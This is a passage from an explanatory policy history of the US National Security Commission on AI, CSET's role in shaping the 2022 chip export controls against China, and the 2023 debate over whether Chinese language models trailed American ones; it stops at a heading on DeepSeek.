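Matheny got his seat through Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people. He also spoke publicly for the commission, discussing its recommendations on export controls and AI safety on the podcast Eye on AI in August 2020. CSET promoted an interview in which he explained why the commission wanted AI war games and a working group with allies. After the final report, CSET and the commission held a joint event on the findings. Matheny was the clearest link between the two organizations. Other CSET researchers seem to have reached the commission mainly through their publications.

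The commission did much of its work in public. It streamed five plenary sessions, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, and sent Congress recommendations as it went along. Congress enacted some of them before the final report appeared. But the commissioners also dealt with classified material, which outsiders can't check.

### The claim that China could overtake the United States

In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners wrote that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". *Chapter 9*, on strategy, is milder. It acknowledges that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, and gives China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it.

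The evidence is easiest to see in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, which the commission circulated with footnotes in January 2021. The first four claims below come from the draft, and the last two come from the final version of the chapter on protecting technology.

| Claim about China | Evidence that the commission cited |
|---|---|
| It is already America's equal in some areas of AI and ahead in some applications | A 2020 article by Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt |
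| It could overtake the United States within the next decade | A 2019 ranking of countries by the news company Tortoise Media |
| It aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Creemers and colleagues' translation of the 2017 plan |
| Its armed forces are investing in drone swarms to challenge the US Navy | Elsa Kania's 2019 testimony, and a paper she wrote for the Brookings Institution in 2020 |
| It aims to become a "science and technology superpower" by 2050 | CSET's translation of a 2016 innovation strategy |
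| Its theft of American technology costs $300 billion to $600 billion a year | The head of US counterintelligence, quoted in The Guardian |

The commission had good evidence of China's aims but little of its strength. It supported its claim that China was already an equal by citing an article its chairman had helped to write. It based its forecast on a single index. The commission admitted that such indexes usually favored the United States, so it must have been relying on the trend, as Ding's later account of the final report also suggests. Ding pointed to trends in highly cited papers and in startup investment, but only the trend in papers has held up.

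The language also became more alarming between January and March. In the draft, China had the might, talent and ambition "to challenge" American leadership, which became "surpass" in the final report. The draft described China as a peer in "some areas", but Schmidt and Work wrote "many areas" in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the final report.

A less noticeable change between the draft and the final report may matter more. In the draft, the commissioners wrote that AI was "a very different kind of general purpose technology" from electricity, but that the two moments were similar. They warned that using AI is a slog, and concluded that whoever turned it into applications first would have the advantage. Ding, who thinks diffusion decides these contests, could have agreed with most of that. In the final executive summary, the commissioners wrote that AI is "not even comparable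 to a general-purpose technology like electricity" and that its advances "confer significant first-mover advantages". That is close to the definition of a race, and the opposite of what Toner, then on CSET's staff, had told another congressional commission in 2019.

In the strategy chapter, the commissioners described China's researchers and companies as integral to the field, and wrote that Chinese strength worried them only because a single-party authoritarian government ran the country. A more modest estimate of China's abilities would therefore have answered only part of their case.

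### CSET in the footnotes

A sample of 76 notes gives an idea of how the commission used CSET's research. It consists of the first 34 notes in the draft, and 42 from the final report's material on strategy toward China and on protecting technology. Four of the 76 cite CSET publications. Two more cite work that people with CSET posts published elsewhere. They fall into three groups:

- **Chinese aims:** CSET's translation of the 2016 strategy, and Kania's work on drone swarms.
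- **Talent:** a 2019 CSET study by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues on keeping AI experts in the United States, and a paper by Zwetsloot for a Johns Hopkins laboratory.
- **Other subjects:** a CSET report on automated cyberattacks, cited to show that hackers already have AI tools, and another on private investment, cited for the growth of the AI industry worldwide.

None of the six is about Chinese weakness or dependence on foreign suppliers, and none measures Chinese strength. The sample doesn't include the notes on chipmaking equipment, where the commission may well have relied on CSET more heavily.

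CSET's work on talent influenced the commission most. The 2019 study used 43,000 immigration records and career data on 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities. In it, CSET warned that without changes to immigration policy the United States could lose an asset in the "international competition for AI leadership". The commission asked Congress to make visas and green cards easier to get. It also used Zwetsloot's finding that 85 to 90 percent of Chinese doctoral graduates stay in the United States to argue against cutting most research ties with China.

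The commission was careless with figures from CSET. To support a warning that the best scientists might be staying away, its draft said that in 2018, 39 percent of international students turned down American universities to study at home and 59 percent to study in another country. Together, those shares would have left American universities with almost no new foreign students. The numbers probably come from a survey in which universities could give several reasons for falling enrollment.

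### The missing spending estimate

Acharya and Arnold's memo estimated that the U.S. and Chinese governments spent about the same amount on AI research. It came out a month after the commission had said in its interim report that China was investing more. None of the 76 notes cites the memo, although a member of the commission ran the institution that published it.

The commission may have accepted part of the correction. Neither the executive summary nor the online version of the strategy chapter repeats the claim that China invests more. But the commissioners still wrote as if China had overwhelming funds, saying in the draft that even large technology companies "cannot be expected to compete with the resources of China". This was a poor prediction, since American companies now spend several times as much on AI infrastructure as China does.

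CSET's estimate might have prompted questions about the commission's main funding request, which was for the government to double civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That is almost four times the top of CSET's range for China, $8.4 billion, which includes military research. But the commissioners had other reasons for the increase. They noted that federal research spending had fallen from over 2 percent of GDP in the 1970s to 0.7 percent in 2018, and they worried that only a few big companies could afford to make breakthroughs. A commissioner who accepted CSET's figure could still have voted for $32 billion, but would have had trouble presenting it as keeping up with Beijing.

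### Money, chips and visas

The $32 billion was well beyond what Congress had just approved in its new AI law, according to Peterson (2021), who covers science policy for the American Institute of Physics. Schmidt and Work cited a total of $40 billion, and the other $8 billion was probably for defense research. They called the total "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. The executive summary sets a 2025 deadline for the Pentagon to be ready to use AI throughout its operations, but gives no Pentagon budget.

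Congress provided far less money for civilian AI research than the commission wanted. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts federal spending on non-defense AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against the commission's target of $16 billion. American private AI investment passed $109 billion in 2024. The American lead in AI investment did not depend on the research budget that the commission thought urgent, though universities may still have needed it.

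The commission was more precise about chips. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and Schmidt and Work suggested spending perhaps $35 billion to revive American manufacturing. In 2018, Danzig had questioned this kind of fixed lead as a goal.

For export controls, NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) starts from what a government can realistically block. The commissioners thought controls on algorithms would fail because anyone can get them, and that sweeping controls on ordinary chips would hurt American companies. Chipmaking machines were a better target. China bought 29 percent of the world's imports of such equipment from 2014 to 2018, and none of the largest makers were Chinese. The commission asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a policy of refusing licenses to sell China two kinds of lithography machine,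 which print circuits onto silicon:

- extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced
- argon fluoride immersion machines, an older type that can still make chips at the 16-nanometer level and below

The second item was new. Only EUV machines faced restrictions at the time, van Gerven explained in the Dutch trade magazine Bits & Chips, because the Dutch government had let an export license lapse in 2019. The commission proposed much lighter controls on AI chips themselves. Sellers would have to report their sales every quarter and certify that Chinese buyers would not use high-end chips for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance.

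The commission also adopted the fear of technology transfer, though its online chapter on the subject cited counterintelligence officials, the Justice Department and a scientific advisory group rather than Hannas and Chang. It proposed extra visa checks for researchers with ties to foreign military or intelligence institutions, and a public database of organizations with a record of improper transfers. Organizations could appeal their listing. These proposals were narrower and fairer than Hannas and Chang's "extralegal" category.

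### Speed, risk and talks with China

Press coverage mostly assumed that a race was under way. The Washington Times wrote that the United States risked "getting left behind in China's dust". Inside Defense, a trade publication, observed that the commission looked at most subjects "through the lens of competition with China".

Scharre had already warned in *Foreign Affairs* against thinking of AI as a race, as had Toner, Ding and Zwetsloot. Their objection applies to the commission, which gave the Pentagon four years to become "AI-ready". The commissioners answered with a line from the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry." They wanted more testing of military AI and acknowledged that badly designed weapons could escalate a conflict. But when they warned about haste in the draft, they stressed that it would make Americans lose confidence in AI. Scharre worried that each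 side's haste would make the other hurry too, which a national testing program does little to prevent.

The commission's proposals for dealing with China directly were a better response. It recommended that the United States:

- state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from China and Russia
- discuss with rivals how AI could affect stability in a crisis
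- develop international standards for testing and using autonomous weapons, though not a global ban, which it considered unworkable and against American interests
- hold regular high-level talks with China on science and technology, both to cooperate on problems such as climate change and to air complaints

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) advised keeping talks on military AI separate from those on science, so that quarrels over other matters would not stop them. This was sensible, and close to what Danzig and the donors behind CSET had wanted. The commission also rejected a general break with China, and Klein led with that point in the South China Morning Post.

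These proposals were much less prominent than the warnings. The eight-page executive summary has one paragraph on the risks of AI weapons and doesn't mention the science talks.

### Where the alarm came from

Most of the alarm in the final report probably came from Schmidt. He had made the same argument since 2017, before CSET existed, and the commission cited him as an authority on whether China had caught up. His forecast had also become gloomier. In 2017 he assumed the American lead would last five years. By the time of the final report, according to FedScoop, he and other commissioners were saying China was only a few years from passing the United States. Work had shared his alarm from the beginning.

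Congress contributed to the sense of a race by asking how to keep an advantage, which implied that somebody was trying to take it away. The companies had an obvious interest in the answer. The commission recommended cloud computing for researchers and wanted the government to help create markets for AI, and all four companies could expect to sell into them. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that their executives wrote the passages on China. Intelligence officials supplied the largest figure for technology theft, and whatever else they told the commissioners in secret can't be assessed.

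CSET added little to the alarm about Chinese strength. Its translations and Kania's work supported mostly accurate claims about what China wanted, and its talent research supported welcoming foreign scientists. A more serious criticism is that its reassuring work had so little effect, even though Matheny, its director, had a vote on the commission and his staff had published the best available estimate of Chinese government spending. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) records that the commissioners approved the report unanimously, so Matheny endorsed its warning that China could surpass the United States as well as its proposals for talks.

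## CSET staff in the Biden administration and the 2022 chip export controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted strict limits on the machines that make advanced chips, but only reporting rules for most sales of AI chips. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted both, cutting off sales of the best AI chips to every buyer in China. Several of the officials behind this policy came from the think tank CSET. CSET had published much of the case for controls before these officials entered government, but it had also advised against banning chip sales to ordinary Chinese companies.

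### From Georgetown to the White House

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) is the fullest account cited here of how the rules came about. It is based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021, four people from CSET had moved to the White House science office and the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president.

| Person | At CSET | In the Biden administration | Afterward |
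|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director, from January 2019 | Senior technology and security posts at the NSC and the science office, from March 2021 | President of RAND, from July 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | Senior director for technology and national security at the NSC, from January 2021 | Anthropic, the AI company |
| Ben Buchanan | Senior faculty fellow | NSC director for technology and national security, from 2021; later White House special adviser on AI | Johns Hopkins University |
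| Saif Khan | Research fellow and author of its main chip studies | NSC technology staff, from 2021 | Out of government by 2025 |

Buchanan and Chhabra were interested in the subject before they joined the government. Buchanan (2019) testified on export controls to the Senate Banking Committee while he was at CSET. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al. 2020), which Chhabra co-wrote, proposed ways for democracies to cooperate on AI.

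They also had allies from elsewhere. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled a small group that arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. He named Chhabra, Khan, Teddy Collins and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

Three months before the rules came out, Matheny left the White House for RAND, a large nonprofit that does much of its research for the US government. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, which had kept funding CSET after he left the center, gave RAND more than $15 million for work that included AI and biosecurity. Lennart Heim, who had studied computing power at GovAI, also moved to RAND and became a prominent analyst of the controls. RAND thus joined the small circle around CSET and GovAI, which shared a funder.

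### Why a weak China could be held back

CSET's case for controls began with the cost of computing. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020) argues that researchers could no longer build leading AI systems affordably without the newest chips. Over three years of use, chips made with the latest methods were at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with older methods. For training, chips specialized for AI were also 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as ordinary processors. The combined advantage was 100 to 10,000 times. At the low end of that range, a training run that cost $100 million on the best chips would cost $10 billion on old general-purpose ones.

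CSET's fuller technical study, *AI Chips*, explains where the savings come from. Smaller transistors run faster on less power. AI chips also do many simple calculations at once, round numbers more coarsely, and keep data close to the circuits that use it. A company with older chips could still train a model, but its electricity bill would soon become unaffordable.

Very few companies can make such chips. According to *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020), 94 chipmakers could produce chips at 180 nanometers, the leading technology of 1999. Only three could make or were planning to make them at 5 nanometers, the leading technology of 2020: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. A new factory at that level cost more than $10 billion, up to 80 percent of it for equipment.

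The market for chipmaking equipment was even more concentrated. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold more than 90 percent of it, and China made about 2 percent. Only two firms, the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon, sold the lithography machines needed for chips at 45 nanometers and below. Only ASML made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed to mass-produce the most advanced chips.

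Chinese-owned factories had 15.2 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity, but Khan and his CSET colleague Carrick Flynn calculated that their share was 3 percent when advanced production was given more weight. SMIC, China's top chipmaker, received subsidies worth over 40 percent of its revenue, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the three leading chipmakers. Khan and Flynn estimated that if the three equipment-making countries stopped selling China machines for making chips at 45 nanometers and below, its quality-adjusted share would eventually drop to 0.2 percent.

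CSET's staff favored a hard policy because they thought China was weak in chips. An embargo on something China could make for itself would only cost American companies sales, but China depended on a handful of foreign suppliers, so three governments could decide what its factories were able to make. Jeffrey Ding had looked at the same weakness and drawn a calmer conclusion about the race. He and Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, also supplied some of the theory behind the policy. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan 2019) cites their forthcoming paper on "strategic assets" for the idea that a country becomes vulnerable when it relies on a few foreign suppliers for something it can't easily replace.

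Khan and Flynn were less relaxed about the future. Chinese factories were only about three generations behind, and progress at the frontier was slowing. Subsidized factories could therefore catch up if they kept buying foreign machines. The case for acting quickly depended on believing both that China was weak now and that it might not stay weak.

### Block the machines, sell the chips

CSET's researchers mostly wanted to restrict chipmaking equipment. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) argued that general-purpose AI software was already free online, so controls on it would fail and would drive away foreign researchers. Flynn considered chipmaking machines a much better target because they were rare, enormous and hard to copy. ASML produced only a few dozen EUV machines a year, at $116 million each.

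Flynn thought broad controls on AI chips would be counterproductive unless strict controls on chipmaking equipment came first. His example was China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used its own, and the machine became the fastest in the world. The ban gave Chinese chip designers experience, along with hundreds of millions of dollars that would have gone to Intel.

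The most detailed plan was in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), published the month Biden took office. Khan ranked eight groups of options by preference. Khan recommended that the government try to slow the growth of China's chip factories through export controls on lithography machines, other equipment, materials and the software that links a chip design to a factory. If that failed, the government could restrict the software and designs that Chinese chip designers used. Once China depended on imported chips, the United States and its allies could decide which Chinese customers received them.

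Khan also compared the effects of setting the threshold for an equipment ban at different chip sizes. A ban on equipment for chips at 45 nanometers and below would limit Chinese factories to chips 25 times as costly to use as the best, but would put $9.6 billion of expected 2021 equipment sales at risk. A threshold of 16 nanometers would limit them to chips only five times as costly, with $1.1 billion of sales at risk. He thought a threshold of 28 or 16 nanometers would last longest.

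He insisted that the allies should "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". Chinese companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on foreign chips, far more than their government's $15 billion a year in subsidies, and those purchases kept American and allied firms ahead. A broad ban could "severely and irreparably harm" the American chip industry. He wanted to refuse chips only to the Chinese state, supercomputing centers, human rights violators and organizations working with the military.

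One of Khan's proposals was closer to the worries of CSET's donors than to ordinary export policy. Sellers would report who bought advanced AI chips and how many, so that governments could withhold chips from anyone who developed AI so recklessly that it might start a "race to the bottom" on safety. Using controls to supervise dangerous AI in this way depended on China continuing to buy the chips.

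CSET had considered the drawbacks of export controls. In 2019 Khan warned that equipment makers would lose revenue, that some might move to countries without controls, and that China could retaliate. His 2021 plan would have compensated the companies with research money equal to their lost gross margins.

### How the rules were made

The Trump administration had already tested the main tools. In 2019 it put the telecom company Huawei on a trade blacklist. This had little effect because suppliers could keep shipping goods that never passed through the United States. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods made anywhere with American technology, and TSMC then stopped making chips for Huawei. Trump officials also pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export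 control bureau under Biden, told The Wire China that he sees "a continuity of action" between the two administrations (*Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*).

CSET was not the only think tank interested in equipment. *AI Export Controls for National Security*, from CSIS, made a similar case. But Gregory Allen, now at CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence were the two most influential outside institutions on the question.

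During the presidential transition, Biden's team told the incoming technology staff to start working on controls for chipmaking equipment. A White House supply chain review also recommended these controls in June 2021, according to Global Compliance News. The staff added AI chips to the plan and decided to use the foreign direct product rule so that foreign factories couldn't fill the gap. Several officials described Chhabra as a key architect who brought the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments together. A former Commerce official said the team "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

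Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was their patron. Buchanan gives him much of the credit for listening to a few specialists while the rest of the White House was busy with COVID-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, Sullivan asked why the United States wouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Two months later, the Biden administration used the foreign direct product rule against Russia, before it had used the rule on China's AI industry.

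Biden approved the chip export controls on China by early 2022. He told his staff to be "surgical" with the controls but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more generally. CSET didn't publish its study of AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records until June 2022, so the study can't have prompted his decision, though it probably helped to defend it.

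Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip, which was about to enter full production. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on August 2, China held military exercises and fired missiles into the waters around the island. A former official said that the exercises "clarified" the need to move quickly. Later that month the government told Nvidia that it would need licenses to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China.

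After months of negotiating with the reluctant Dutch and Japanese governments, the administration went ahead without them. Estevez called this "a down payment" to show the United States was willing to bear costs itself. Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts in January 2023, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to follow.

### CSET's advice beside the rules

CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes the October rules as the most expansive export control action in decades. The table compares them with Khan and Flynn's earlier recommendations.

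| Subject | CSET's advice, 2019–2021 | The US rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Refuse almost all licenses for advanced Chinese factories | Much the same |
| The line for processors | 28 or 16 nanometers | 16 or 14 nanometers |
| Lithography | Dutch and Japanese controls on EUV and immersion machines | Left to the two allies, who agreed to join in January 2023 |
| Allies | Act together, or not at all | The United States acted alone first |
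| AI chips | Sell to civilian buyers; refuse the military and human rights violators | Refuse every buyer in China |
| Chips made abroad with American tools | Claim authority narrowly, if cooperation fails | Claimed from the start |
| Repairs | Stop foreign firms from servicing machines in advanced factories | American companies barred from doing so |
| Large cloud purchases | Vet the buyers | No controls |

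The equipment rules were close to what CSET had proposed. The chip rules were much tougher than its proposals, and Khan was one of the officials who wrote them. Buchanan attributes this partly to evidence, published in 2020 by researchers who later founded Anthropic, that AI systems improve predictably as developers use more computing power. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 seemed to confirm it. That made computing power more valuable, whoever in China was using it. The difficulty of telling civilian buyers from military ones probably mattered too.

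The government acted alone despite Khan's warning, but the cost he feared did not follow. Nvidia's sales in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its revenue fell from 21 percent to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Nobody at CSET in 2021 had predicted an AI boom large enough to make up for the lost Chinese orders. In August 2022 Biden signed the CHIPS Act, which provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry. Buchanan credits Chhabra and Khan with important work on the act.

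Other critics revived Khan's earlier argument. A CNAS commentary (2023) called the controls too broad to last because they covered harmless commercial buyers. It warned that if Chinese customers pushed American firms out of the market, Washington would lose a means of governing AI. ITIF (2025) supported keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military but called closing the whole Chinese market to American companies "a cure worse than the disease".

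### What officials said the controls were for

The official justification was military. Estevez, a former Pentagon procurement official, compared advanced chips to better radar. He expected AI to speed up command, logistics and autonomous weapons, and said the United States should never send its forces into "a fair fight". The documents explaining the rules also mentioned nuclear weapons and code-breaking, which need powerful computers with or without AI.

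Sullivan described a broader aim in a speech three weeks before the rules came out. The United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as chips, but he said this was no longer enough: "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible." This went beyond the commission's goal of a two-generation lead and is hard to reconcile with Danzig's warning that superiority is not the same as security.

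AGI played little part in the public case for the controls. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that they "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies" and that everything in the official justification was true. But he also said he had arrived in 2021 with a conviction about powerful AI that he couldn't yet prove. A belief in fast AI progress probably explains why he and his colleagues cared so much about computing power before ChatGPT came out, while the military argument was the one that could persuade several government departments.

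Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, called the military explanation "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He argued that the PLA could get the computing power it needed anyway, and that the controls were really about economic competition. He is right that a ban on sales to every Chinese company reaches far beyond the armed forces. But that doesn't make the military motive insincere, since officials also believed that a general lead in AI would become a military one.

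### Whether the controls slowed China

The evidence that the controls worked is indirect, because nobody can observe what China would have achieved without them. The best sign is China's shortage of chips. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that China could make only about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Estevez said in 2026 that Chinese developers name high-end computing as their biggest shortfall. They must link larger numbers of weaker chips, which costs more and uses more power. Estevez never expected a huge gap, and sees the controls as a way to gain time.

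In 2019 Khan predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, and this still looks right. In 2020 he wrote that a concerted allied effort could stop China from making state-of-the-art AI chips, which he defined as 16 nanometers or smaller, for at least ten years. SMIC has since made AI chips for Huawei well below that threshold.

The joint effort was incomplete, however. Schneider pointed out to Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment to China roughly doubled after the controls began. Subsidiaries and factories that weren't on the blacklist could still buy machines, and the Dutch and Japanese rules were looser than the American ones. In 2024, news reports suggested that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei.

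Nvidia found a gap in the chip rules almost immediately and designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, the Commerce Department later concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training AI as the restricted ones. The department banned them in October 2023, using a measure of computing power per unit of chip area. Buchanan wishes the government had used that measure from the beginning. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, well before December 2024, and might have used the foreign direct product rule to restrict equipment rather than negotiating.

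Critics say the controls spurred China's chip industry instead of holding it back. The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a polemical newsletter article, reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* raises the more measured concern that Chinese investment in advanced chips is rising while American firms lose the sales that pay for their next generation of products.

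Estevez answers that Beijing had already decided to replace foreign technology. He cites the government's first big chip fund, started in 2014, and Made in China 2025, its industrial plan from 2015. This is a good reply about the government's intentions, but it is weaker about customers, because Alibaba and other Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips. By taking these away, Washington gave Huawei buyers it would have struggled to win. Flynn had described this effect in his supercomputer example.

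Both effects are probably real, and the slowing effect has been larger so far. Nvidia has estimated that it could eventually earn $50 billion from AI chips in China, according to Newsday, and Huawei's expected sales are only about a quarter of that. But Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have stayed fairly close to American ones despite the chip shortage, and the balance between the two effects could change once Huawei's production catches up with demand.

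### The controls under Trump

Biden's officials kept extending the rules until they left office. In January 2025 they issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which set conditions on chip sales to most of the world. In May, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, although Estevez says that it remains on the books and the government doesn't enforce it.

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with Biden's rules. In August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. It later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which Estevez described as "multiples better" than the limit he and his colleagues had set. Khan had argued in 2025 that unlimited sales of a weakened version of a newer Nvidia chip would amount to canceling the export controls, because Chinese companies could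 make up for lower quality by buying more chips.

Most of the people who might have resisted had left. Trump's staff closed the NSC's technology directorate, where the CSET alumni had worked, and the export control bureau lost at least 30 percent of its policy and licensing staff. One former official compared the situation to "trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

Some Trump officials now reverse CSET's original reasoning. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, complained that Biden's rules assumed China couldn't make enough chips to export. If it could, he argued, restricting American sales would only hand foreign markets to Huawei. In this dispute, those who think China is stronger want a looser policy, while Lutnick's low figure for Chinese production supports keeping the controls.

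In 2026 the limits on chipmaking equipment and on Nvidia's best chips were still in place. Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would use the foreign direct product rule to force allies' equipment makers to follow American restrictions. Estevez opposes it because he thinks negotiating with allies works better than forcing them. He is more worried about Chinese companies legally renting advanced chips in data centers abroad, a gap that Khan proposed closing in 2021.

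## The 2023 argument that Chinese language models lagged, and what followed

In the spring of 2023, a few months after the first chip controls, Congress was discussing whether to regulate American AI companies, and several industry leaders brought up China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May that regulation might slow American companies so much that China or somebody else would move ahead. Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, said the same month that the United States was in "a relatively precarious position" and had to move fastest. Eric Schmidt had said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

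The argument that regulating American technology companies would help their Chinese competitors predates chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress around 2018 that breaking up Facebook would strengthen its Chinese competitors, and *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on an online forum, traces the same worry through debates on privacy rules. This argument is strong only if Chinese companies are close behind. In 2023, Jeffrey Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University, tried to show that Chinese companies were not close behind.

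### Ding and Xiao's 26 models

The evidence came from *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao 2023), a GovAI study of 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. Ding and Xiao recorded who built and paid for each model, how much computing it took, which chips its developers used and how outsiders could get access. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and read Chinese online discussions. The sample is uneven because it includes image and video generators, and one small model that took a few minutes to train on a single chip.

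Ding and Xiao compared the largest language models with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The unit of computing, a petaFLOP/s-day, is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3,650 |
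| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 billion | 4,095 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | 3,634 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 207 billion | 796 |
| PLUG | Alibaba | 27 billion | 427 |

PanGu-α was bigger than GPT-3 but received about a fifth as much training because Huawei's team stopped early. Alibaba planned to train PLUG for 120 days and stopped after 35. Ding and Xiao took both as signs that some developers were short of computing power. Some of their figures are inconsistent. They wrote that Chinese developers had passed GPT-3 in size within a year and gave Yuan 1.0 as an example, but their list dates it to October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. The same list gives ERNIE 3.0 Titan less than a seventh of the compute they report for it in the text.

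The models' dependence on American chips was clearer. Seventeen of the 26 used Nvidia chips, three used only Chinese ones, and the developers of the other six didn't say. The Chinese government was also more involved than Western governments, with three state-sponsored laboratories funding or building many of the models. Ding and Xiao thought one of these laboratories, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was China's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at AGI. Access to the models was limited, and when Ding and Xiao applied to use the four systems open to the public in January 2023, two required them to explain who they were and what they wanted to do.

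Ding and Xiao were most critical of WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy had announced in 2021 as a model ten times the size of GPT-3. It was a collection of separate models, and no paper clearly described the giant one. But overall they judged the best Chinese models "not far behind" the best Western ones. They based this on size, which is a rough guide at best, and on English-language tests, where a Baidu model had set a record.

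### The essay in Foreign Affairs

Two months later, they and Toner made the much stronger claim that China trailed its competitors in large language models by "years, not months". *Foreign Affairs* published their article, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), on June 2.

They first argued that Chinese models performed worse than American ones. Chinese researchers had told them that the gap with the best American models was two or three years, and perhaps more. Baidu had introduced Ernie Bot, China's supposed answer to ChatGPT, with prerecorded clips, and users found that it struggled with basic math. China's science minister seemed to share their view of the gap, saying in March 2023 that China "must wait" for results comparable to ChatGPT's, according to The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower* (2023).

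Toner, Xiao and Ding then gave reasons to expect the gap to last:

- Chinese laboratories mostly reproduced and adjusted research published abroad, like a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. If the leaders slowed down, the Chinese would probably slow down too.
- Chinese factories could make only chips several generations old, so developers needed American ones.
- Censorship made chatbots risky for the companies that ran them. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that his country's models couldn't count to ten, because eight and nine suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square killings.
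- Chinese regulation was already stricter than anything Washington was considering. A draft from April 2023 would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data.

They concluded that Congress could regulate AI without giving up the American lead, and suggested it consider outside audits, transparency and legal liability. They noted that Americans had overestimated rivals before, as in the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War.

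The essay's most important number, "two or three years", had the weakest evidence, since it was the opinion of researchers its authors had spoken to, not a measurement. Ding gave Asterisk a lower figure the same month, saying Chinese laboratories had taken about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, after the period the GovAI study covered, which could explain some of the change from "not far behind" to "years". Readers of the essay wouldn't have known that two of its three authors had sounded less certain in April.

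### Who used it

The essay helped people who already wanted regulation make their case. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, called it "fantastic" on Twitter the day after it came out, and said fear of China shouldn't be an excuse to avoid regulating. Ding made a related case on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *The AI Race*, whose hosts wanted an answer to people who asked "What about China?" He mistakenly said there that the 2022 chip controls applied only to military buyers, and the producers issued a correction.

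In September 2023 Ding testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee that American analysts were overestimating China's ability to put AI to use, as Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post. This argument about diffusion is separate from the one about how good Chinese models are. No bill or vote is known to have depended on either argument.

By July 2025 the White House had taken the opposite view. The Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the AI Race", and *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, opens by describing a government that treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

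### DeepSeek in January 2025

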